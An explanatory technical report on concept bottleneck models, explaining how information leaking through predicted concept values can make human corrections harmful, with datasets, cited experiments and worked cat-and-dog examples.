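# How concept leakage makes human corrections to concept bottleneck models unreliable

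## Concept bottleneck models and how a person corrects them

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that makes its decision in two steps. Using a fixed, human-readable list of properties, called concepts, it first estimates which are present in an input and then predicts a label from those estimates. Given a photograph of a bird, it might estimate "has black wings" and "has a striped chest" and then name the species. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the design its present form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They trace the idea to work from 2009 on recognising faces and animals. That approach became less popular as networks that predicted labels directly from pixels became more accurate. To revive it, they take an ordinary network, resize one layer to have one unit per concept, and add a training penalty that pushes each unit to match its concept.

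Much of the appeal of concept bottleneck models is that a person can correct the concepts they predict. A radiologist who notices that the model has mistaken an artefact on an x-ray for a bone spur can change that one value and have the model work out the diagnosis again. An ordinary network has no layer of named concepts to correct. However, later experiments showed that entering a concept's true value by hand can fail to fix a wrong decision, or even make a correct decision wrong. Many researchers attribute this to leakage, the extra information that predicted concepts can carry beyond what their names describe.

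### The concept encoder and the head

The first part of the model, the concept encoder *g*, turns an input *x* into a list of numbers ĉ = *g*(*x*), one per concept. The second part, the head *f*, turns those numbers into the predicted label ŷ = *f*(ĉ). The encoder is usually a large image network and the head a small one, often a single linear layer. In the strict design, the head receives only these numbers, which is why the model is called a "bottleneck".

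In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) give an example of a correction. The encoder fails to detect a bird's striped chest, so the head receives a faulty list of concepts and outputs the wrong species. A user switches "striped chest" on, and the head runs again on the edited list and outputs the right species.

The encoder can pass concepts to the head in several formats. For a yes/no concept, the encoder's raw output is a logit, an unbounded score. The sigmoid function, σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), converts a logit ℓ into a probability between 0 and 1, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5. A model with logit concepts passes the raw scores to the head, and a model with soft concepts passes the probabilities. A model with hard concepts passes only 0s and 1s, which it usually gets by rounding each probability. Some later models represent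 each concept as a vector, and a correction in these models replaces one vector with another.

An encoder might put "black wings" at 0.85 for one photograph and 0.95 for another. Both values mean that the wings are black. The difference between them is an off-semantic value, meaning that it is unrelated to whether the concept is present. Rounding removes this difference, but soft and logit models pass it on to the head. In a logit model, the same two photographs have scores of about 1.7 and 2.9.

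### Three recurring datasets

Most of the evidence on corrections comes from a few datasets in which every example has a label and a set of concept values.

| Dataset | Input | Concepts | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds) | 11,788 photographs | 112 yes/no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape | 200 species |
| OAI (Osteoarthritis Initiative) | 36,369 knee x-rays from 4,172 patients | 10 graded signs, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space | Severity of arthritis, 0 to 3 |
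| MIMIC-III early warning score | 796,250 time steps from the hospital records of 17,289 patients | 22 yes/no findings, such as "severe fever" | Warning score, 0 to 15 |

Each dataset has a quirk that affects what a "true" concept value means. Crowdworkers without birding expertise annotated CUB, one worker per annotation, and the results were noisy. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species: if more than half of the crows in the data are marked as having black wings, every crow is labeled that way. They also dropped attributes found in fewer than ten species, which cut the original 312 to 112. All birds of a species share one list of concept values, so the list nearly identifies the species. However, a shared value can be wrong for the bird in the picture, for instance when males and females differ.

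In OAI, the concepts describe the individual knee, and radiologists use them directly to grade arthritis. The early warning score is more artificial. It sums points for abnormal vital signs (three for severe hypotension, one for mild fever). The hospital records contain no concept labels, so Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) defined the 22 concepts themselves in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*.

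### What the head receives in training

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. Independent training fits them separately, and the head learns from the true concepts. In use it then receives the encoder's predictions, which it never met in training. Sequential training fits the encoder first and afterwards trains the head on the encoder's predicted concepts. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

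task loss + λ × concept loss,

where the task loss measures the error in the label and the concept loss adds up the errors in the concepts. Here too the head learns from predicted concepts, and its errors also reshape the encoder. Only independent training, then, gives the head the kind of values that a person will later put in.

The weight λ sets how much concept accuracy counts in training. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer need not represent the concepts. As λ approaches infinity, the model approaches the sequential one. Koh and colleagues chose the λ with the best task accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high, which was 1 for OAI and 0.01 for CUB.

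Of the three bottleneck models, the joint one was the most accurate on CUB. It misclassified 19.9% of test birds, compared with 24.3% for the sequential model, 24.0% for the independent one and 17.5% for an ordinary network. On the x-rays, the joint and sequential models had the same error, and the independent one was slightly worse.

With a low λ, a joint model can have a small error rate per concept and still get at least one concept wrong in almost every photograph. At λ = 0.01, Koh and colleagues found that the joint model got 3.1% of individual CUB concepts wrong, slightly fewer than the other two models. Havasi and colleagues replicated the set-up and measured the share of photographs in which the encoder got all 112 concepts right. It fell from 47.7% at λ = 1 to 0.1% at λ = 0.01, while label accuracy rose from 75.4% to 82.1%.

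### Carrying out a correction

An intervention sets a concept in the bottleneck to a value a person has chosen, before the head uses it. A correction is an intervention that sets the concept to its true value, whether or not the model's prediction was wrong. For example, if the encoder gave "black wings" a probability of 0.85 and the wings are black, a correction still changes the value to 1.

When a person corrects a concept and the model's prediction changes, this does not show that the concept causes the outcome. In Koh and colleagues' example of a swollen knee, supplying the true value of "swelling" can improve the prediction of arthritis even if swelling does not cause arthritis, as long as the two are correlated.

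To correct a soft concept, a person overwrites its probability with 0 or 1 and runs the head again. On OAI, where the concepts are grades, Koh and colleagues copied in the true grade. Logits are harder to correct because no finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 0 or 1, as Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. The usual workaround, which Koh and colleagues introduced for CUB, is to take all the logits that the encoder produced for that concept over the training data and write in their 95th percentile for "present" or their 5th for "absent".

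That rule is a convention, and it can produce weak corrections for rare concepts. If only one bird in twenty has some attribute, the 95th percentile of its logits lies near the border between birds with it and birds without it, so the value a person enters for "yes" can be only a weak indication that the attribute is present. Koh and colleagues called the procedure ad hoc. They also trained a joint model whose head received probabilities, which made corrections straightforward but raised the error on CUB from 19.9% to 22.4%.

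In the basic design, correcting one concept leaves every other concept at its predicted value, even when the result makes no sense. For example, CUB stores wing colour as separate yes/no concepts (red wing, black wing and so on), so switching "red" on does not switch "black" off. Experimenters therefore correct related concepts as a group, so that one answer about wing colour sets all the wing-colour concepts at once. Koh and colleagues also used CUB's record of which body parts are visible to avoid correcting concepts about parts hidden in the image, such as the belly.

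Most experiments on correcting these models involve no person. Instead, a program looks up the true concept value in the dataset and substitutes it for the model's prediction. Koh and colleagues call this stand-in an oracle and say that it makes their CUB results optimistic. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) also criticizes the assumption that people are always certain and correct, and introduces a relabelled version of CUB in which annotators could express doubt.

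Bogani and colleagues tested concept models with real users. Their 705 participants either labeled emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or sorted sparrows into two species, and some could edit the model's six concepts. Concept models improved the joint accuracy of person and machine only when the task felt difficult, the concepts were easy to identify, and people used the controls. Because these models had independently trained heads, the study gives evidence about how people behave but little about leakage.

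The standard way to report oracle experiments is the intervention curve, which plots task accuracy against the number of concepts or concept groups corrected. It runs from the model's unaided accuracy to its accuracy with every concept set to its true value. The curve rises if corrections work as intended, but its shape also depends on the order of the corrections. Koh and colleagues fixed one order in advance for OAI, starting with the concept whose correction helped most on held-out data, but picked groups at random for CUB. A steeper curve on one dataset may therefore be due only to a better order. Even in these first experiments, some curves fell.

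### Leakage and incomplete concept sets

Leakage is information in a predicted concept, about the label or about other concepts, that the true concept value does not carry. Making this exact takes one quantity from information theory. The entropy H(*Y*) measures how uncertain the label *Y* is, in bits, and H(*Y* | *C*) is the uncertainty that remains once the true concepts *C* are known. The mutual information between two quantities is the amount by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other, and it too can be taken with the concepts already known. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage in this way, with Ĉ for the predicted concepts:

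I(*Y*; Ĉ | *C*) = H(*Y* | *C*) − H(*Y* | Ĉ, *C*).

Suppose two equally common species have the same true value for every concept in the list, including black wings. The true concepts then leave one bit of uncertainty about which of the two species is present. Suppose the encoder gives "black wings" a value of 0.95 for the first species and 0.85 for the second. Both values correctly indicate black wings, but the head can use the difference to tell the species apart every time. This removes the remaining uncertainty, so the leakage is one bit. If a person replaces both values with 1, the head can no longer use that difference.

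Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, separates task leakage, where a predicted concept carries more information about the label than the true concept does, from inter-concept leakage, where the extra information is about another concept. Almudévar and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a unit should hold no information about the input beyond its own concept, so even a trace of the background behind the bird would count as leakage. They observe that ordinary training does not enforce this. The concept loss rewards a unit for containing its concept but does not penalise it for containing more, so in the extreme a unit could encode the whole photograph. In practice, researchers cannot compute these amounts of information exactly for continuous, many-dimensional outputs, so they use estimates and indirect measures.

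The two look-alike species also illustrate an incomplete concept set, which is one that leaves out something the input reveals about the label. Formally, the label and input have positive mutual information given the true concepts, I(*Y*; *X* | *C*) > 0. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) uses the looser condition H(*Y* | *C*) > 0, which also counts uncertainty about the label that the input cannot resolve. The two conditions are equivalent whenever the input fully determines the label.

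Havasi and colleagues measure completeness as the information that the concepts carry about the label, divided by the information that the concepts and input together carry about it. The score reaches 1 when the concepts are complete, as they are for the full concept lists of both CUB and the early warning score, so experimenters have to withhold concepts to study incompleteness on these datasets. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete sets are normal outside such benchmarks, because annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that a task will need.

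A designer can also pass the missing information from the input to the head through a residual path, a set of extra units that are not tied to any named concept. The head then computes ŷ = *f*(ĉ, *z*), where *z* stands for the extra units. A correction changes entries of ĉ but leaves *z* unchanged. Koh and colleagues considered such a path but saw that the extra units might carry the same concept the person is trying to change.

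### Intervention harm

An intervention curve shows accuracy for the particular order in which an experimenter happened to correct the concepts. Verghese and colleagues define a quantity for any set of concepts *S* that a person might choose. Let R(*S*) be the risk after correcting the concepts in *S*, meaning the task loss averaged over the data, with all other concepts at their predicted values and any residual path unchanged. R(∅) is the risk before any correction. The intervention harm is the difference:

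η(*S*) = R(*S*) − R(∅).

A positive η(*S*) means that true information made the model worse on average. Because η(*S*) is an average, a correction can still do harm on some inputs when the value is zero or negative. η(*S*) is called the endpoint harm when *S* contains every concept, and a partial harm when *S* contains only some. A model with *k* concepts has one endpoint but 2^*k* − 2 partial sets that contain at least one concept, which is more than a thousand trillion sets for 50 concepts. Verghese and colleagues expect most real corrections to be partial, because a person facing hundreds of concepts will check a few and leave the rest to the model.

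## How the final classifier comes to depend on leaked values

A correction can make a model worse even though it replaces an estimate with the truth. During training, the encoder's concept values differ slightly from one label to another, and the final classifier, or head, learns to tell labels apart by those differences. The corrected value lacks them, so the head loses information it learned to use.

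Havasi and colleagues illustrate this with cats and dogs. Both animals have fur and a tail, so the two concepts cannot separate them. But an encoder can give "fur" a slightly higher value than "tail" for cats and do the reverse for dogs, and the head can compare the two. The numbers below are illustrative and come from no experiment. Cats and dogs are equally common. The encoder outputs (fur, tail) = (0.95, 0.85) for every cat and (0.85, 0.95) for every dog, and the head computes

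P(cat) = σ(20 × (fur − tail)).

For a cat the difference is 0.1, so P(cat) = σ(2) = 0.88, and for a dog P(cat) is 0.12. The model labels every animal correctly, and its mean log loss (minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the right label) is 0.127. A head that received the same two values for every animal could do no better than give each label a probability of 0.5, with a loss of 0.693.

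### Why training rewards shifted concept values

Joint training minimises the task loss plus λ times the concept loss. An encoder that outputs 0.90 for both concepts in every photograph has a concept loss, summed over the two concepts, of 0.211. The shifted encoder above has a concept loss of 0.214, but its task loss is 0.566 lower, so the shift reduces the total loss at any λ below about 180. The concept loss increases so little because one concept's value rises as the other's falls. All the values stay well above 0.5, so concept accuracy does not change. Havasi and colleagues describe the same trade-off in words, and add that a λ below 1 favours the label even more.

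Raising λ discourages large shifts but still allows small ones. If the encoder is good enough to output 0.99 for both concepts, moving to 0.95 and 0.85 increases the concept loss by 0.194, so the shift reduces the total loss only when λ is below about 3. The encoder could instead output (0.99, 0.98) for cats and (0.98, 0.99) for dogs, while the head's weight rises from 20 to 200. The task loss is again 0.127, but the concept loss rises by only 0.01, so this shift reduces the total loss up to a λ of about 55.

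Trained models behave similarly. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) measured both task leakage (about the label) and inter-concept leakage (about other concepts). Leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero, and some models learned the task poorly when λ exceeded about 10. Logit concepts leaked more than soft ones, and raising λ reduced their leakage less.

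In the same experiments, two conditions increased leakage. One was an incomplete concept set. When Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from the training data, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts cover, so the model can learn to encode signs of spread in the value for tumour grade. If a doctor then corrects the grade, the recommendation changes for reasons unrelated to grade.

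The other condition is a head that is too simple for the task. If the label depends on combinations of concepts and the head is linear, the encoder can compute those combinations and store the results in the concept values. Using an overly simple head raised leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons.

Leakage can also appear when the concepts fully determine the label and the head can compute it from them. In one synthetic task, the label is 1 if either of two concepts is present. Parisini and colleagues found that at λ = 1 the predicted values of the first concept still varied with the second concept and with the label. At λ = 0.01, the distribution of these values looked more like the label's than the concept's. The researchers suggest that this duplicated information can help correct errors, since the head can still find the label when one concept prediction is poor. Concept accuracy did not reveal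 the leakage, because with a cut-off of 0.5 the λ = 1 model was about as accurate on the concepts as a model with hard concepts.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) classifies leakage as shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a cue that predicts the label in training but that its designers didn't intend it to use. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a real danger but objects to treating the two concepts as one, because shortcuts affect neural networks in general and have their own literature on remedies.

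### Why the head learns to read the shifts

Sequential and joint training adjust the head's weights to reduce the task loss on the encoder's outputs, without reference to what each concept means. The loss is lowest when the head outputs the true probability of each label given those outputs. If off-semantic values separate the labels, a head that uses them has a lower loss than one that does not.

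In the cat and dog example, this dependence starts with the first training step. If the head starts with zero weights, it gives every animal a probability of 0.5. Each cat then pushes both weights up in proportion to its concept values, and each dog pushes both down. Because cats have the higher fur values, the fur weight gets a small net push upwards (0.025 per animal). The tail weight gets an equal net push downwards. After this one step, the head already favours "cat" when fur exceeds tail. The weights keep growing unless something penalises their size, because larger weights always reduce the loss further on these data. With the true values, which are (1, 1) for every animal, the pushes cancel exactly and the head learns nothing from either concept.

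The resulting weights are misleading. A weight of −20 on "tail" suggests that having a tail is strong evidence against a cat, but every cat in the data has one. The weight makes sense only with this particular encoder, which scores tails lower on cats.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, observed the same kind of distortion in a trained model. Each example had three independent coordinates, and the label was 1 if at least two of them were positive. The model received concept labels for the signs of only two coordinates. Those signs determine the label when they agree, which happens half the time. Otherwise the label depends on the third coordinate, which is equally likely to be positive or negative, so a head that reads only true concept values can be right at most 75% of the time. The jointly trained model exceeded 90%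 accuracy. Each of its two concept units also predicted the sign of the missing coordinate, with an AUC of about 0.75. (AUC is the chance that a unit scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) In these experiments the head's weights also overstated the importance of the first concept. Adding a spare unit for the missing coordinate did not reliably help, because the unit did not consistently learn to represent it.

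### Leakage when the encoder never sees the label

Leakage also occurs in sequential training, even though the encoder learns only from concept labels and is then frozen, so the reward described above is absent. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain this geometrically. A simple encoder computes a soft concept as σ(*w*·*x* + *b*), where *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. The product *w*·*x* gives the input's position along one direction, and the sigmoid preserves the order of points along it. Predicting the concept label requires only knowing which side of a boundary the input falls on, but the soft value also shows how far the input is from that boundary.

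They built a dataset to isolate this effect. Its points form four clusters in a plane, two above a horizontal boundary (concept present) and two below it (concept absent). On each side one cluster has label 0 and the other label 1, so the true concept says nothing about the label. But the clusters lie at different heights:

| Height of cluster centre | True concept | Label | Soft value if *w* points straight up with length 1 |
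|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | absent | 0 | 0.12 |
| −1 | absent | 1 | 0.27 |
| 1 | present | 0 | 0.73 |
| 2 | present | 1 | 0.88 |

The soft values in the last column were calculated for this report as an illustration. Each is on the correct side of 0.5 and identifies its cluster, and therefore its label. Lockhart and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier as the head, which copies the majority label of the three training points with the closest concept values. It predicted the label with 85.6% accuracy from soft values and 49.5% from rounded ones, averaged over 20 runs. In a second dataset, where no point had any of the concepts, accuracy was 98.1% from soft values and 47.4% from rounded ones. The geometric argument is exact only for a one-layer encoder. The encoders they tested also had a hidden layer, so the projection acted on the hidden features instead of the raw coordinates.

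Mahinpei and colleagues had already shown the effect with images of handwritten digits. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, trained an encoder on the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", and trained a head to predict whether a digit was odd or even. Both concepts were absent from every image, so their true values could not help the head tell odd from even, yet it reached 69% accuracy. The two soft values correlated with the main direction in which the images varied (−0.72 and −0.67), and that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy. In a version of the same test, Lockhart and colleagues got 67.3% with soft values and 50.5% with rounded ones.

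How much information leaks depends on the format of the concept values passed to the classifier. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' datasets, the true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. A sequentially trained classifier reached 95.9% when the encoder passed on unbounded scores and 89.5% when a sigmoid first limited them to between 0 and 1. A network without concepts reached 99.3%.

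Leakage can also grow with the number of concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through a set of digit images and used the side each image fell on as a meaningless "concept". One such concept predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 59.2% accuracy in soft form and 55.8% in hard form. With a hundred, accuracy rose to 92.4% and 78.3%. Under the definition used here, only the gap between soft and hard accuracy counts as leakage, and it grew from 3.4 to 14.1 percentage points. Mahinpei and colleagues take the rise in hard accuracy as a sign that hard concepts leak too, but the true concept values themselves carry that information.

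A recent experiment suggests the same for label-free models, which are trained without human concept labels. Their encoder learns to match the scores that a separate image-and-text model gives to written concept descriptions, and a linear head is then fitted to the encoder's continuous outputs. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, shuffled the concept labels across training images so that they carried no information about the picture. On a task with 100 categories, the accuracy of a model with hard concepts fell to 1%, which is chance, while the label-free model still reached 65.3%, almost as high as with the real concept scores. In a separate test, Park trained the models on the unshuffled concept labels and then set every concept to its true state, which sharply lowered the label-free model's accuracy.

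An encoder can also retain information that doesn't help predict the label. Almudévar and colleagues tested a concept bottleneck model on images of coloured shapes, where the label was the shape and the viewing angle was irrelevant. The concept units still removed about 21% of the uncertainty about the angle, beyond what the true concepts revealed. On its own, such leakage does little harm to corrections, because the angle doesn't help the head predict the shape.

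In a last case from Lockhart and colleagues, the head relies only on the encoder's justified uncertainty. In their third kind of dataset, the concept is impossible to determine for every point with label 0 and clear for every point with label 1. A good encoder outputs about 0.5 for the first group and values near 0 or 1 for the second. The head learns to predict label 0 when the encoder is uncertain and reaches 99.7% accuracy, against 51.9% with rounded values. If a person then supplied the true concept for an uncertain point, the head would receive a 0 or 1 and predict label 1. This correct intervention would make the prediction wrong, even though the encoder had worked as intended.

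### What overwriting a value does

In the cat and dog model, every animal has fur and a tail, and every predicted value is at least 0.85, so no concept is wrong. A careful user might still confirm one or both concepts by setting them to 1.

| Concepts set to 1 | Head's input for cats | Head's input for dogs | P(cat) for cats | P(cat) for dogs | Accuracy | Mean log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
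| None | (0.95, 0.85) | (0.85, 0.95) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 100% | 0.127 |
| Fur | (1, 0.85) | (1, 0.95) | 0.95 | 0.73 | 50% | 0.681 |
| Fur and tail | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | tie | 0.693 |

Setting both concepts removes the difference between cats and dogs, so the head can do no better than chance. Setting only fur leaves the tail values different for cats and dogs, but the head compares them with a fur value that is now higher than both, so it classifies every dog as a cat. Setting only tail would make it classify every cat as a dog.

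Part of the problem is that a correction sets the unit to 1. Almudévar and colleagues point out that the true state of a concept does not determine the value its unit should have, because that value also depends on whatever else the unit encodes. For animals with fur, the fur unit is 0.95 half the time and 0.85 the other half, never 1. If the user's "yes" set the unit to the average, 0.90, the head would still classify every animal correctly, and the loss would rise only to 0.313. The damage from a single correction therefore depends on both the leakage and the number used to represent "present".

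Correcting a concept that is actually wrong can fail in the same way. Suppose the encoder misses the fur on a dog and outputs (0.10, 0.95). The head classifies it as a dog with near certainty. If a user notices the missing fur and sets that concept to 1, the head receives (1, 0.95) and its prediction changes to "cat". If the encoder makes the same mistake on a cat, the correction works, because changing (0.10, 0.85) to (1, 0.85) changes the prediction from "dog" to "cat". The user cannot tell from the concepts whether the correction will work.

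### Splitting the harm into information loss and misreading

The last two rows of the table have almost the same loss for different reasons. After the full correction, the head's input no longer identifies the animal in the picture. After the partial correction it does, since a tail value of 0.85 still means a cat, but the head maps that value to the wrong probabilities. A short derivation, new to this report, separates the two effects using only the standard identity for cross-entropy, another name for the average log loss.

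Let *Z* be whatever the head receives and *q*(*Y* | *Z*) the probabilities it outputs. The average log loss is then

R = H(*Y* | *Z*) + K(*Z*).

The first term is the uncertainty about the label that remains once *Z* is known, which no head can avoid. The second, K(*Z*), is the head's own error, measured as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the head's probabilities *q* from the true probabilities *p* of each label given *Z*. For a single input, the divergence is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over the labels, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p* for every label.

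Before any correction *Z* is the list of predicted concepts Ĉ, and after a full correction it is the list of true concepts *C*. Intervention harm, as Verghese and colleagues define it, is the loss after the correction minus the loss before, so

harm = [H(*Y* | *C*) − H(*Y* | Ĉ)] + [K(*C*) − K(Ĉ)].

The first bracketed term is the information loss, and the second is the misreading. For a partial correction, a list of corrected and predicted values replaces *C*. If the model has a residual path, the units in that path are part of the head's input both before and after the correction, and the correction does not erase the information in them.

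In the example, the predicted values identify the animal exactly, so H(*Y* | Ĉ) = 0 and the whole initial loss of 0.127 comes from the head, which is right but underconfident. The two corrections divide as follows, in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats).

| Concepts set to 1 | Information loss | Misreading | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.681 − 0.127 = 0.554 | 0.554 |
| Fur and tail | 0.693 − 0 = 0.693 | 0 − 0.127 = −0.127 | 0.566 |

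The harm from the partial correction comes entirely from misreading, since a new head trained on inputs such as (1, 0.85) and (1, 0.95) could classify every animal correctly. The harm from the full correction comes from information loss, which no new head could undo. The full correction's misreading is slightly negative because a probability of 0.5 is the right answer for an input of (1, 1), so the head's own error disappears.

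Losing information only hurts a head that was using it. Before correction, a head trained on true concept values gives every animal a probability of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Correcting both concepts destroys the same 0.693 of information as before, but this head's error falls from 0.693 to 0, so the harm is zero. This agrees with Espinosa Zarlenga's point that no property of the concept values alone can guarantee that corrections work, because the outcome also depends on the head.

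### What changes when the concept set is complete

If the concept set is complete, the input says nothing about the label beyond what the true concepts say, so H(*Y* | *C*) = H(*Y* | *C*, *X*). The encoder computes Ĉ from the input *X* alone, so Ĉ cannot reveal more about the label than *X* and *C* do together. It follows that

H(*Y* | *C*) = H(*Y* | *C*, *X*) ≤ H(*Y* | Ĉ).

The first bracket is then zero or negative, and any harm from correcting every concept must come from misreading. Havasi and colleagues attribute the failed corrections in their experiments to the removal of leaked information, but both of their datasets had complete concept sets, so the true values carried at least as much information about the label as the predicted ones. The corrections failed because the head had learned to use that information in a different form. Koh and colleagues' explanation, a shift between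 the values seen in training and those entered by hand, fits this case better.

This can happen in the task where either of two concepts makes the label 1. Suppose the encoder gives the first concept a high value whenever the label is 1, and the head has learned to use only that value. For an input with only the second concept, correcting both values gives (0, 1). These values determine that the label is 1, but the head outputs 0 because it uses only the first value.

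The guarantee covers only full corrections. Information can still be lost when a person corrects only some concepts of a complete set, because the encoder may have stored information about one concept only in its value for another. In an extreme case, the label equals the second of two independent concepts, but the encoder always outputs 0.5 for the second concept and records its true state in the first, as 0.95 or 0.85. Correcting only the first concept then removes all the information the head had about the label. Correcting the second as well would restore the information, but the head never learned to use that value because it was always 0.5 during training.

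### When a correction still helps

The information loss from a full correction can itself be divided in two:

H(*Y* | *C*) − H(*Y* | Ĉ) = I(*Y*; Ĉ | *C*) − I(*Y*; *C* | Ĉ).

The first term on the right is leakage as Ragkousis and Parbhoo define it. The second is the new information in the correction, which is the information about the label that the true concepts contain and the predicted ones do not. A correction lowers the average loss when this new information exceeds the leaked information the correction removes plus any increase in the head's error. That is most likely when the encoder makes real mistakes on concepts that matter for the label, and when the head uses those concepts in the way their names suggest. If the encoder already predicts the concepts well, a correction adds little new information and can still remove leaked information.

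A correction can still work despite leakage, as adding a concept to the illustrative model shows. The new concept is "retractable claws", which cats have and dogs do not. The encoder usually outputs 0.95 for it on cats and 0.05 on dogs, and the head adds 6 × (claws − 0.5) to its score before applying the sigmoid. Suppose the encoder misjudges one cat's claws and outputs 0.05. If the rest of the score is 2, the total is 2 − 2.7 = −0.7, so P(cat) is 0.33 and the model predicts "dog". Correcting claws to 1 raises the score to 5 and P(cat) to 0.99.

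Fur and tail still leak in this model, but correcting them no longer changes any decision on animals whose claws the encoder predicts correctly. Setting fur to 1 for an ordinary dog raises P(cat) from 0.01 to 0.15, which makes the model less certain but not wrong. With all three concepts set to their true values, P(cat) is 0.95 for cats and 0.05 for dogs. If the head had relied so heavily on fur and tail that its claws weight was near zero, the true claws value would not have affected its answer.

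## The view that leakage must be removed for corrections to work

A person correcting a leaky model cannot see how heavily the head relies on leaked values. A radiologist who changes "bone spurs" from present to absent expects the diagnosis to change as it would for a knee without bone spurs, but the head may also have used that number to infer how narrow the joint space is. Some researchers conclude that a correction has a predictable effect only if the unit for a concept encodes only that concept. Corrections that help on average across many patients do not meet this standard, because the radiologist is correcting the model on one x-ray and cannot know whether the correction will make that diagnosis worse.

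### Models with a single concept

The view goes back to Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), who asked in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* how much information a unit carries when it is the only one in the bottleneck. They trained models on the OAI knee x-rays with one of the ten concepts at a time, so the head received a single number. For comparison, they gave another head the true grade of that concept. If a unit held only information about its concept, its model should do about as well as the head given the true grade.

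| What the head receives | Error with one concept, lowest to highest | Mean over the ten concepts | Error with all ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model's predictions | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential model's predictions | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent model's predictions | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

Error is the root mean square error of the predicted arthritis grade, averaged over five runs. The joint model had a lower error than the true concept in all ten cases, by 0.11 to 0.36. Naming the unit after a different concept also made little difference. The best one-concept joint model had an error of 0.44, which came close to the error of the joint model with all ten concepts. A unit labeled with one sign of arthritis in effect held an estimate of the arthritis's severity, and a person who corrected it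 would replace that estimate with the grade of a single sign.

Margeloiu and colleagues describe the sequential and independent models as performing about as well as the true concepts, since neither encoder has an incentive to learn the label. But in their results, the sequential model beat the true concept in nine of ten cases, mostly by 0.03 to 0.09, and tied in the other, with standard deviations below 0.01. This small advantage suggests that some information leaks even when the encoder never sees the label.

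In a second test, on the CUB bird dataset, Margeloiu and colleagues examined how the head uses the concepts. They applied integrated gradients, which divides a prediction among its inputs according to how much each one contributed, and compared the result with the same analysis of a head that reads true concepts. The R² between the two (1 is perfect agreement) was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint one. They read these low scores as evidence that the predicted concepts serve as stand-ins for the label.

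Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only kind that achieves all three aims of the design: showing which concepts matter, predicting the label from the concepts alone, and accepting corrections. They did not test corrections themselves but relied on the intervention curves of Koh and colleagues, in which independent models responded better than joint and sequential ones. The one-concept models are also an extreme case, because they lack nine tenths of the concept list, and Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on λ.

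Independent training does not guarantee that the encoder uses the right part of the picture. When "wing pattern" was traced back to the pixels, the important pixels covered the whole bird in both the independent and joint models. However, the tracing methods may be poorly suited to these models.

### Remedies that leave leakage in place

Keeping the label away from the encoder does not stop leakage, so the label's influence on the encoder cannot be its only cause. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this with sequentially trained models of handwritten digits. They point out that an analyst could easily misread such results, because the predicted probability of "increased tremors" can be a good guide to Parkinson's disease even if tremors themselves are not.

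In their task with three independent coordinates and concept labels for only two, they then added a spare third unit to give the model room for the unlabeled concept. This might have kept information about that concept out of the two labeled units. But over repeated runs, the spare unit's AUC for the unlabeled concept varied widely and averaged 0.4, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. In some runs, the unit held information about the two labeled concepts instead.

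Leakage persisted even when the concept list was complete. With labels for all three concepts, each unit still predicted the other two concepts with an AUC above 0.6, although the concepts were independent in the data. So joint training itself caused part of the leakage.

The last method they tested was concept whitening, a 2020 method that aligns units with concepts and forces the units to be uncorrelated. They trained such a model to tell whether a handwritten digit was less than 4, aligned two units with "is a 1" and "is a 2", and left the other units free to learn "is a 3". The units passed the method's own tests of purity, yet each could be used to predict all three concepts.

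There are two reasons for this. First, the purity tests reduce each unit to one summary number, while the head reads a much larger set of values. Second, uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If *u* is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then *u* and *u*² have zero correlation, but *u* determines *u*². Mahinpei and colleagues therefore recommend penalising mutual information directly when the concepts should be independent.

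### Requiring a unit to hold nothing else

Almudévar and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models have no real bottleneck, because the concept loss doesn't prevent a unit from encoding information beyond its concept. They argue that this calls into question both the validity of corrections and the interpretability of the model.

Suppose the encoder gives "fur" a logit of 4 for cats and 5 for dogs. The concept loss is 0.018 for a cat and 0.007 for a dog, so making the logits equal would barely reduce the loss.

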